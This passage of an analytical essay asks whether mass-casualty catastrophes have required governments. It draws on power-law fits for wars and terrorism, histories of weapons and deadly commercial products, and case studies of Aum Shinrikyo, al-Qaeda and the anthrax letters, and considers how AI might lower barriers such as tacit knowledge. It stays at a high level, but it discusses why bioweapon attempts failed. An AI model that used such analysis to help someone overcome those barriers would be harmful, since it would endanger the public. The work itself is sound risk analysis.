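Totals don't show how likely the very largest events are. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, and his co-authors have studied this for wars and terrorist attacks. They fit a *power law*, a curve in which the chance of an event with exactly *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, in which large events become rare more slowly.

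To find the chance of an event with at least *x* deaths, we add up the chances of every size from *x* upwards, which gives

P(at least *x* deaths) ∝ *x*<sup>−(α − 1)</sup>

So an event ten times larger is rarer by a factor of 10<sup>α − 1</sup>.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database of attacks since 1968. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses the Correlates of War project's record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Each paper's curve describes only events above a minimum size.

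| | Terrorist attacks | Wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| Events above the minimum size | 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths | 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths |
| Fitted exponent | 2.38 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.07 |
| Ten times larger | 24 times rarer | 3.4 times rarer |
| A hundred times larger | about 575 times rarer | about 11 times rarer |
| A thousand times larger | about 14,000 times rarer | about 39 times rarer |
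| Largest event | 2,749 deaths (New York, 2001) | 16,634,907 battle deaths (Second World War) |

The largest war killed about 6,000 times as many people as the largest terrorist attack, even though the count for the war excludes civilian deaths. All the terrorist attacks in the database together killed about 40,000 people.

We can estimate from the curves that a war between states would kill a million people roughly once in 50 years, and a terrorist attack roughly once in 430,000 years. If the future resembled the past, terrorism would hardly matter as a cause of catastrophe.

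Wars in which one side is not a state fall somewhere in between. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that civil wars since 1946 have killed about 21,000 people in battle on average, against 93,000 for wars between states. It also finds that both kinds of war can become ten or even a hundred times deadlier from one year to the next, but that civil wars tend to become less deadly once they are very large, while wars between states can keep escalating. There are exceptions, such as the Chinese civil war, which killed more than a million people in battle after 1945.

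### How far the curves can be trusted

The estimate for terrorism assumes that the curve holds far beyond the data, since a million deaths is more than 360 times the toll in New York. Small errors in the exponent also produce large errors in the estimate. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks that killed at least ten people. At 2.4, one such attack in ten million would kill a million people, compared with one in a million at 2.2 and one in a hundred million at 2.6.

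Even large wars have been too rare to show whether the risk of them has changed. Fewer have broken out between states since 1945, and many people think this reflects a lasting change. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and most of them contained a peaceful period at least as long. He calculated that the present peace would have to last about another hundred years before we could rule out luck. If the risk has stayed the same, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century.

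The two datasets also differ in what they count as one event. A war counts as one event even if it lasts for years and covers a continent, while the terrorism database records each attack on one target, in one city, on one day. It splits September 11 into three events. If it combined a group's attacks over several years, as a war total does, the largest terrorist events would be larger. The massacre in El Fasher, carried out by a non-state group, killed many more people than the attack on New York, but UCDP classifies it as one-sided violence in a war. A curve for all killing by non-state groups would have a heavier tail than the curve for terrorism alone.

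The most serious problem is that the terrorism curve describes attacks made mostly with guns and bombs, not with the self-copying weapons that Joy feared. The exponent differs between types of weapon, according to the 2009 study. A change in the weapons available to terrorists could therefore change the shape of the curve as well as the number of attacks.

If AI tripled the number of severe terrorist attacks but left the exponent at 2.38, an attack that killed a million people would still come only about once in 145,000 years. If the number of attacks stayed the same but the exponent fell to 1.53, the figure for wars between states, such an attack would come about once in 30 years. No evidence suggests that AI will change the exponent by that much, but the example shows that the main worry is AI helping people to use weapons with no natural limit on their death toll. Even a few such people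 could make the historical record almost irrelevant, whereas more people carrying out ordinary attacks would add to the death toll without making a catastrophe likely.

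## What particular technologies did, and who used them

Death counts do not show who built the technology used to kill. The builder and the user of an AI system will often be different people, so it helps to examine who built older technologies as well as who used them.

### Weapons that governments built and used

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a technology that only governments have built and used to kill. The US government built it through the Manhattan Project and dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. By the end of that year, the bombs had killed 90,000 to 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki.

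The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, five times the original estimate, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). Around 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the fissile material, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the centre of the scientific research. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the first four devices at $5 billion in 1996 dollars. On these figures, a private group that stole all of Los Alamos's work would still have had to pay nearly all of the project's cost.

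Germany began large-scale gas warfare at Ypres in 1915, using chlorine from its chemical industry, and its enemies soon used gas too. Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments directed all of these attacks, but gas was a minor weapon in a war in which artillery killed millions.

Gas killed far more people in the Holocaust. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, roughly 2.7 million of them in killing centres, mostly with gas. The means were ordinary commercial products. At Auschwitz the SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide that a German company had sold for years to fumigate ships and buildings. At Treblinka it used engine exhaust. Plenty of people outside the government could have bought either. They didn't have a police force to round up the victims, or railways and guarded camps, and without those nobody could have used a pesticide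 to murder people by the million. (A British court hanged two of the men who supplied Zyklon B, so private sellers shared the guilt, but the state directed the killing.)

Japan's army ran the deadliest biological weapons programme on record. Its Unit 731 experimented on prisoners in occupied Manchuria, and the army spread plague and other diseases in China. Williams, Lewis and colleagues estimate in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that those attacks killed tens of thousands of people or more. Some estimates are as high as several hundred thousand.

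The Soviet Union later built a much larger biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian. Nobody has confirmed that the Soviet Union used these weapons in war. Williams and colleagues note that many states pursued biological weapons in the twentieth century but seldom used them. They cite some estimates of 0.68 to one bioterrorist event a year, compared with 0.21 uses a year by states, though the typical bioterrorist attack kills no one.

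The history of biological weapons only partly supports the claim that a catastrophe would require a government. States have had nearly all the capability and have done nearly all the killing, but even they have not killed a million people with these weapons. That could be because germs make poor weapons, or because governments feared retaliation and infecting their own people. If fear was the reason, a group with less to lose might not be deterred.

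### Accidents in government laboratories

In 1979 a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air through a fault in its exhaust system, and at least 68 people died. The government built the plant to make weapons but didn't order the release, so it was an enabling state. For years, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

The influenza pandemic of 1977 may have been a far deadlier accident. The strain had circulated in the 1950s and then disappeared. It returned almost unchanged, although a flu virus that spreads among people for twenty years normally changes a good deal. It mostly infected people in their mid-twenties or younger, since older people had been exposed to it before. Williams and colleagues say the leading explanations are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial. The usual estimate is about 700,000 deaths.

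The first reports came from China and the Soviet Union, where the state ran the laboratories. If either explanation is right, a government enabled an event that nearly met the threshold for a catastrophe, probably while trying to protect people from influenza. But the origin is still disputed, and a vaccine trial gone wrong is a different kind of failure than an accident in a weapons plant.

Experts also disagree about the origin of COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts. In a 2024 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, most experts thought a natural origin was likely, but roughly a fifth gave some other origin a probability above 50%. If the virus escaped from a state laboratory in China, an enabling state has already caused a catastrophe.

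The record of accidents is also biased. The smallest ones go unnoticed, and it is hard to prove where the largest began, partly because those responsible have strong reasons to hide it. The known cases are therefore mostly medium-sized accidents in relatively open countries. Sverdlovsk is an exception because it happened in a closed country, and investigators needed more than a decade to establish what had happened there.

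Laboratory accidents don't need a government, either. In 1967, workers in Germany and Yugoslavia caught the previously unknown Marburg virus from a shipment of monkeys, and seven people died. In 1978, Janet Parker became the last person known to have died of smallpox, after catching it at the medical school in Birmingham, England, where she worked. The number of maximum-containment laboratories worldwide grew from only a few in the 1980s to about 69 in operation or under construction by 2022.

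### Dynamite, rifles and drones

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) is the main history of how lethal technologies reach people outside governments. Cronin, a scholar of international security, argues that new technologies have given ordinary people "weapons of mass violence previously monopolized by the state".

Cronin distinguishes closed innovation from open innovation. In a closed period, governments pay for the important inventions and restrict access to them, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open period, companies and hobbyists develop technology for sale, and buyers find uses the inventors never planned. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), she compares the present with the late nineteenth century, when the public could order chemicals and explosives by post.

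Her main example of an open technology is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel developed as a safer explosive for mining and construction. He patented it in 1867 after experiments in a shed behind his family's home in Stockholm. He tried to control it through patents, but competitors brought out as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to restrict something that railways and mines depended on. In Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881, and anarchists used it on every continent except Antarctica.

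Hammes (2020) reports in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, that most of the 1,291 bombings Cronin counted happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. Cronin takes this as evidence that attacks followed the supply of explosives. The pattern is suggestive, but the factories were also near industrial cities, which had more potential victims and more anarchists. Better evidence is that bombings fell in Europe after governments restricted explosives, but continued for decades in the United States, which did much less to restrict them.

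The whole anarchist wave, however, killed or injured only thousands of people. Armies killed millions with high explosives, which Nobel, a private inventor, had developed for civilian use. Cronin notes that his blasting cap became the model for detonators in everything from artillery to atom bombs, and that another of his explosives made rapid-fire artillery possible. This history gives some support to the government thesis, although Cronin wrote the book mainly to warn about terrorists.

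The Soviet state developed the AK-47, an **automatic rifle**, for its own army and at first kept it secret. Under Khrushchev it began to supply the rifle and the means of making it in return for influence and trade. Factories opened in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. Rebels in many countries soon had the rifle. Cronin reports that rebels won 34.9% of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She sensibly credits the rifle with only part of this increase, since European empires were also collapsing in those years.

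In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book with a reply, Cronin writes that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year. This is very hard to believe, because the Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 250,000 deaths in 2016 to guns of every kind, including suicides, and many of those deaths happened in the Americas, where handguns are common. The true figure must be much lower. Even 20,000 deaths a year would add up to a million in fifty years, so automatic rifles have probably killed that many in total. Governments directed the killing when their soldiers used the rifles, and other governments enabled much of the rest by giving rifles away.

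**Small drones** went the other way, from shops to armies. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours with a mix of cheap commercial and homemade aircraft, and, according to Hammes, almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. Since then the Russian and Ukrainian armies have made cheap drones one of their main weapons in the war in Ukraine. There is no reliable worldwide count of drone deaths, but these armies have killed far more people with drones than any terrorist group has.

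This bears out an objection that the political scientist Deborah Avant made in the roundtable, that Cronin had ignored how new technology also helps governments do harm. Cronin replied that the book does describe such abuses, but that assessing states was not its main purpose. That is a fair reply, but because the book examines only terrorists closely, its history can't support a comparison between them and governments.

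### Deaths from ordinary commerce

The cases that do most damage to the government thesis involve no weapons.

According to *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet, tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including more than 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. At that rate, tobacco would take about 24 years to kill as many people as Rummel estimated governments had murdered between 1900 and 1987. Companies developed the mass-produced cigarette and sold it for profit, without intending to kill their customers.

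Leaded petrol came from General Motors, whose engineers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. After several workers died making the compound, the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, and his committee found no good grounds for a ban. Drivers burned leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021.

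The WHO attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead, mostly through heart disease, but that includes lead from paint, batteries and cookware. The UN Environment Programme estimates that eliminating leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

Deaths from air pollution are harder to attribute to one product. The WHO attributes 4.2 million premature deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, but some of that pollution comes from dust, farming and wood fires. Published estimates of the deaths from fossil fuels alone range from about one million a year, which would already be a catastrophe every year, to more than eight million. The range is so wide because nobody can observe these deaths individually, so researchers have to estimate how much pollution people breathe and how much a given amount raises their risk of dying, and they disagree about both.

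In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas overnight into crowded neighbourhoods. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates run from 15,000 to more than 20,000. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while most other investigators blamed poor maintenance and safety equipment that was out of service. In either case, no government directed the leak. Forty years earlier, Union Carbide had worked under government direction as a contractor running one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

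| Technology or event | Who developed it | Who used or released it | Deaths | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | US government and contractors | US armed forces | 150,000–220,000 by the end of 1945 | Directed |
| Gas in the First World War | Governments and chemical firms | Armies on both sides | About 90,000 | Directed |
| Gas in the Holocaust | Private firms, for other purposes | Nazi Germany | Most of about 2.7 million deaths in killing centres | Directed |
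| Japanese biological weapons | Japanese army | Japanese army | At least tens of thousands | Directed |
| Soviet biological weapons | Soviet government | No confirmed use in war | None confirmed from attacks | Built the weapons |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Soviet military | Soviet military, by accident | At least 68 | Enabled |
| Influenza, 1977 | Natural virus | Disputed; perhaps a laboratory or vaccine trial | About 700,000 | Enabled, if state research released it |
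| Dynamite bombings | Alfred Nobel | Anarchists and other groups | Thousands killed or injured | Mostly failed to prevent |
| AK-47 and its copies | Soviet government | Armies, rebels and criminals | Probably over a million in total | Directed some, enabled many others |
| Small drones | Mostly companies | Armies and armed groups | No reliable total | Directed most |
| Tobacco | Private firms | Private and state-owned firms | More than 7 million a year | Mostly enabled |
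| Leaded petrol | General Motors | Oil companies and drivers | Over 1.2 million a year, judging by the deaths its removal prevents | Enabled |
| Air pollution from fossil fuels | Many firms and some governments | Power stations, factories, drivers and households | About 1 million to over 8 million a year | Mostly enabled |
| Bhopal leak, 1984 | Union Carbide | Its Indian subsidiary | 3,787 to more than 20,000 | Failed to prevent |

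### Whether governments directed the commercial deaths too

A defender of the government thesis can reply that no government stayed out of these industries. Governments licensed the factories, taxed the products and often owned the companies. The US Army put cigarettes in soldiers' rations until 1975. Government-controlled institutions held shares in Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. State companies mine much of the world's coal and pump much of its oil.

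All of this makes these governments enabling states rather than directing ones, because in most of these cases no government gave an order. People would have bought cigarettes and driven cars anyway. Tobacco taxes even reduce the deaths by discouraging smoking, and the WHO complains that only 41 countries tax tobacco as heavily as it recommends.

State ownership is harder to dismiss as a form of government involvement. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state isn't responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company, unless the company is exercising government authority. China's state tobacco company makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes and shares its leadership and offices with the agency that regulates tobacco. Its managers know that cigarettes kill. If a government directs a famine by knowingly taking grain from starving people, then a government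 that knowingly sells cigarettes is at least close to directing the deaths that follow. Unlike famine victims, smokers choose to buy, though addiction makes this less of a choice.

Tobacco kills several million people a year outside China, many of them customers of private companies. The strict claim that mass death requires a directing state is therefore false, even if we count every tobacco death in China, more than 2 million a year according to the Global Burden of Disease study, as directed by its government.

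Leaded petrol went on killing people until governments banned it, so its history is also evidence against focusing mainly on restraining governments. If AI harms people in the same way, the danger from governments will be that they do too little.

### Whether slow harm is a fair comparison

People who worry about an AI catastrophe usually imagine something faster than lung cancer. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide by Gregory Lewis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues for treating slow harm separately. One worst-case estimate for drug-resistant infections is 100 million deaths over 35 years. Lewis doesn't count this as a global catastrophic risk because he doesn't think it could threaten humanity's future, given that people lived without antibiotics for most of history.

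His rough threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, hundreds of times higher than a million deaths. Neither tobacco nor the Second World War counts as a catastrophe by that standard. His argument is a good reason not to compare tobacco with extinction, but a weaker reason to leave tobacco out of a comparison that starts at a million deaths.

Many smokers die in their sixties or seventies after decades of smoking, whereas a bomb kills children too. Hospitals and governments also keep working when deaths are spread over many years. A slow harm should be less dangerous because people have time to notice and respond, but cigarettes still kill millions of people even though researchers had strong evidence against them by 1950.

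The comparison is fairer for some routes to an AI catastrophe than for others. Tobacco and air pollution are close precedents for diffuse harm, and Critch and Russell's story of automated companies describes the same kind of process, only faster and harder to reverse. But deaths from smoking are not evidence that a cult could kill a million people with a chatbot's help.

The thesis is much stronger if it is restricted to sudden, deliberate killing. Every deliberate use in the table that killed tens of thousands of people within a few years had a government behind it, except perhaps some uses of the rifle by rebel armies. The sudden disasters without a directing state were accidents. Among those, only the 1977 influenza came near a million deaths, and it did so because the virus spread by itself. The 1918 pandemic killed between 50 and 100 million people by the estimate 80,000 Hours gives,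 more than any weapon in the table, without anyone organising it. Contagious pathogens are therefore the hardest case for the restricted thesis, because a group that released one would need much less of the organisation that mass killing has otherwise required.

### Which technologies resemble AI

Training the largest AI models is comparable in cost to the Manhattan Project. At its peak, that project took 0.4% of US GDP, equal to about $122 billion today, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. Global investment in AI has already passed the combined inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and the International Space Station, according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS*. But using a model costs only about as much as a few pounds of dynamite did, and none of the older technologies combined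 such a high cost to create with such a low cost to use.

The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons seems weaker when it comes to **rare materials**. Wellerstein points out that secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union still needed years to produce the plutonium for its first bomb, because it had to build its own production plant. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, and few factories can make them, but this scarcity mainly limits those who train models. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads a published one, can skip the training and needs far less hardware to run it.

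The analogies are least certain about the need for organisation. The Holocaust required thousands of officials and guards to cooperate, and the Manhattan Project needed a workforce the size of a city. Either could have failed if enough people had refused. AI could take over some of that work, which would remove a check on governments and a barrier to small groups. It can't yet do most of the physical part.

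**Private ownership** makes AI more like dynamite or leaded petrol than like the atomic bomb. Cronin contrasts the secret, state-run Manhattan Project with AI research, which companies lead and sell worldwide. Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite because it was useful and profitable, and they have the same reasons to hesitate over AI. But Nobel could not find out who was using his dynamite or disable it remotely. Jennifer Spindel notes in the roundtable that the Chinese company DJI designed drones that sent it their location whenever they took off. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers has even more control, since it can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. Once it publishes the model for anyone to download, it has about as little control as Nobel had.

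Dynamite is probably the best single analogy for a published model. Small groups had easy access to it for decades and never came close to killing a million people. But that record gives no reassurance about the self-copying weapons that Joy feared, because a stick of dynamite explodes once, in one place, and the bomber has to carry it there.

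## Why non-state groups that sought mass death failed

The anarchists who used dynamite mostly wanted to kill particular people or frighten everyone else. A few later groups wanted to kill the population of a city, or nearly all of humanity, and none came close. There are too few cases to learn much from statistics, but the details show what went wrong. AI could help similar groups overcome some of those problems far more than others.

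### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist and yoga teacher, founded the cult Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. At its peak it also had 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). The cult raised money from members' savings and from sales of health food and yoga classes. US senator Sam Nunn put the total at about $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*. Asahara chose doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities as his closest aides.

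The cult became violent gradually. In 1988 a member drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention. The next year his followers killed a member who wanted to leave, then a lawyer who opposed the cult and the lawyer's wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Bleek thinks this defeat led the cult to switch from preparing to survive an apocalypse to trying to start one. By then the inner circle had committed serious crimes, so leaving was difficult.

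Some of the cult's weapons projects were absurd. Members went to Serbia to look through Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium for a bomb. It was more serious about biological weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 it produced many tonnes of material that was supposed to be deadly and released some of it around Tokyo. No one seems to have fallen ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves or a man who reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned.

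The best information about this programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, concludes that the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of anything. The head of the programme had studied viruses, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

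Secrecy also badly hampered the cult. It avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police would trace its purchases. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed.

Aum then relied on chemical weapons, which it could make. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Sources give 13 or 14 deaths because a fourteenth victim died in 2020, after years of severe after-effects. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives more than 5,800 injured, the number who received government benefits, while Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years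 since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026) gives over 6,000.

In all, the cult killed 27 people. One man with a lorry killed 86 in Nice in 2016.

The police did little to stop Aum's biological work. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Aum failed despite having several years, a lot of money and almost no interference, which is evidence that the task was hard. It also means that a more competent group might have had just as long to work undisturbed.

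### What the cult wanted

Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Existential Terrorism* (2023) describes Aum as seeking to destroy civilisation by inciting an apocalyptic war, from which Asahara would emerge as a new Christ. Their shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, specifies a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Starting such a war can't have been the purpose of the subway attack, since the Soviet Union had broken up more than three years earlier.

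Juergensmeyer's interviews, which FJehn summarises, suggest instead that members expected others to start the war. According to Gerteis (2008), Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, thinks the violence was religious and had no specific political goal, and that the gas attacks were meant to show that the government couldn't protect people from the coming apocalypse.

Some of this disagreement may come from asking different people about different years. According to Bleek, Asahara first said that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Ordinary members may never have heard the last version, and those Juergensmeyer met in prison had good reason to deny it. The subway attack itself probably had the smaller purpose of disrupting a police raid that the cult expected at any moment.

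None of these accounts describes a plan by Aum to kill everyone with its own weapons. If Aum wanted a world war, it was relying on governments to do most of the killing.

### RISE, al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Two college students founded RISE, a tiny group, in Chicago in the early 1970s. They wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally enlightened people. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, the plan to repopulate ruled out any method that would leave the planet uninhabitable. The founders grew some bacteria and scaled their plan down to the region around Chicago. Then two recruits became frightened and told the authorities, who arrested the founders in January 1972, before the group had attacked anyone.

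Al-Qaeda had far more support, and in 2002 its spokesman, Suleiman Abu Ghaith, claimed a right to kill four million Americans. Its weapons work was modest by comparison. In the 1990s it tried to buy uranium in Sudan and apparently fell for a fraud. In 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, but they had no nuclear material to give him.

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons project began late. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. (Asahara, by contrast, decided after his own failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, according to Bleek.) The US commission on the September 11 attacks found that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree, spent several months trying to grow anthrax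 bacteria for al-Qaeda near Kandahar. The American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001. By then al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners.

The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in 2001 are a different kind of case because the weapon worked. They infected at least 22 people and killed five of them. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

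If the FBI was right about Ivins, the United States enabled an attack on its own citizens, because it had trained him, paid him and given him access to the pathogen. It responded to the attack by spending more than $70 billion on biodefence, according to an estimate cited in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014). Some of this money paid for research on dangerous pathogens, which gave more people the kind of access Ivins had.

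Ivins probably didn't want mass death. Investigators suspected that he hoped to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. Some of the letters named the disease and others advised taking penicillin, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

Jefferson and colleagues count only three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. These are Aum's attempt, the letters, and a 1984 attack in Oregon, in which followers of the guru Rajneesh made people ill to keep them away from a local election. Jefferson and colleagues describe all three as small attacks meant to cause panic and disruption rather than many deaths. That is right about Oregon and probably about the letters, but it confuses what Aum achieved with what it attempted. Aum made tonnes of a supposed poison, far more than it would have needed just to cause disruption.

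### What stopped each of them

| | Knowledge | Materials | Organisation | Secrecy | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Scientists from the wrong field | Plenty of money, but probably no dangerous strain | Erratic leader who lost interest quickly | Avoided suppliers; stopped work for fear of a raid | Strong, though its final aim is disputed |
| RISE | Two students | Very little | Recruits who did not share the founders' resolve | Recruits informed the authorities | Extreme |
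| Al-Qaeda | One or two scientists | A basic laboratory and no nuclear material | Good at conventional attacks | Depended on a refuge in Afghanistan | Strong, but it had easier ways to kill |
| Anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them | Expert | Available at work | He needed none | The FBI took nearly seven years to name him | Probably not mass death |

Amodei argued that ability and malice rarely occur together, and Ivins and RISE fit that pattern. Only RISE wanted to kill huge numbers of people, and it had little of the ability that Ivins had.

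AI is most likely to relieve the shortage of knowledge. Bleek blames Aum's failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and an expert adviser could have pointed out many of the cult's mistakes. He also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. If the cult had found a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves. Correcting one mistake therefore wouldn't have been enough, and the cult would have needed the kind of long coaching that worries Amodei.

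AI's effect on **organisation** is less clear. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, but they take comfort that this would be much harder for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared belief, and few beliefs could unite people behind such a plan. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three: that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, that nature would be better off without people, and that ending human life is the only way to end suffering.

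In 2023 they knew of no violent group or person who had explicitly adopted the belief about suffering. In 2025 a man whose ideology was close to it bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. US prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. FJehn mentions the attack as a sign that such ideas are spreading.

If AI can do the work of colleagues, a person with such beliefs no longer needs to find anyone who shares them. That person would also be working without the people most likely to call the police, as RISE's recruits did. AI couldn't have stopped Asahara from dropping one project for another, and it might have made the habit worse by giving him plausible plans for all of them.

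AI could make **secrecy** easier or harder. An attacker with fewer accomplices is less likely to be betrayed, but the company whose model he uses may notice what he is asking, unless he runs a published model on his own computer. Either way, he has to buy and store equipment.

AI does little to help a group obtain **materials**. A chatbot can't supply uranium, and it can explain why a strain is harmless but can't provide a harmful one. AI also can't give a capable person a reason to kill, although a chatbot that agrees with everything might strengthen a reason that someone already has. Public talk about AI could also change motives. Al-Zawahiri's memo suggests that prominent warnings can interest a group in a weapon it had ignored.

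### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The hands-on feel that Danzig mentioned is a form of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice or by working beside others and can't fully put into words. Jefferson and colleagues argue that policymakers worry too much about what terrorists can buy or download and forget about tacit knowledge. They call five common beliefs "myths", including the belief that new techniques are making biology easy for terrorists, but say they don't mean the beliefs are simply false.

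Much of the underlying research is by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. Vogel also interviewed scientists who had built a virus in 2002 from its published genetic sequence. One of the hardest steps depended on craft skills, and its difficulty was not apparent from the published protocols. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that state programmes could take several years to go from a laboratory sample to large-scale production, even with experts available. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that hidden programmes are at a further disadvantage because scientists learn by talking to one another, which secrecy restricts.

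Jefferson and colleagues use the sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge, and AI probably affects each kind differently. Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody bothered, or wanted, to write it down. An AI model may be able to supply much of it by combining hints from many sources or working out the missing step.

Other skills are manual and take practice. Amateur biologists in Manchester found that the hardest part of one project was learning to use a basic measuring tool properly, and the more experienced among them said this had taken weeks. An AI model could analyse photographs and explain what went wrong, which should shorten the learning, but the person would still have to practise.

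The last kind belongs to teams whose members know different things. Jefferson and colleagues describe a team of undergraduates in a biological engineering contest who meant to share the work but divided it by specialty when they ran out of time to teach one another. One AI model can provide some knowledge of all those specialties. It is a poor substitute for the trust and routine that a team builds over years of working together, but a small group may not need as much of either.

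The case against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier predates modern AI. Mukunda and Oye, political scientists then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2009 that synthetic biology was "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", because it tries to turn a craft into engineering with standard parts. Scientists at a workshop that Jefferson and her co-authors held answered that aircraft also consist of standard parts, yet the general public still can't build and fly one.

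The analogy is useful but limited. The September 11 hijackers took flying lessons and stole four aircraft instead of having to build their own. The key question is whether AI would only help people who have to build everything themselves, or would also let them use what others have already built.

The student contest is a problem for the sceptics' argument too. Jefferson and colleagues use it to show that beginners need a great deal of guidance from senior scientists, but undergraduates who get that guidance regularly complete ambitious projects. The evidence from 2014 therefore shows that reading instructions is not enough, but it doesn't show that a beginner with a tutor always available would fail. Only trials can measure whether AI is good enough to be that tutor.

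The sceptics were right about the years in which they wrote. In 2008 a US government commission said it was more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. No attack of the kind the commission had in mind happened by then.

### Causing a catastrophe through somebody else

Everything so far assumes that a group has to make its own weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, most of which don't require making one.

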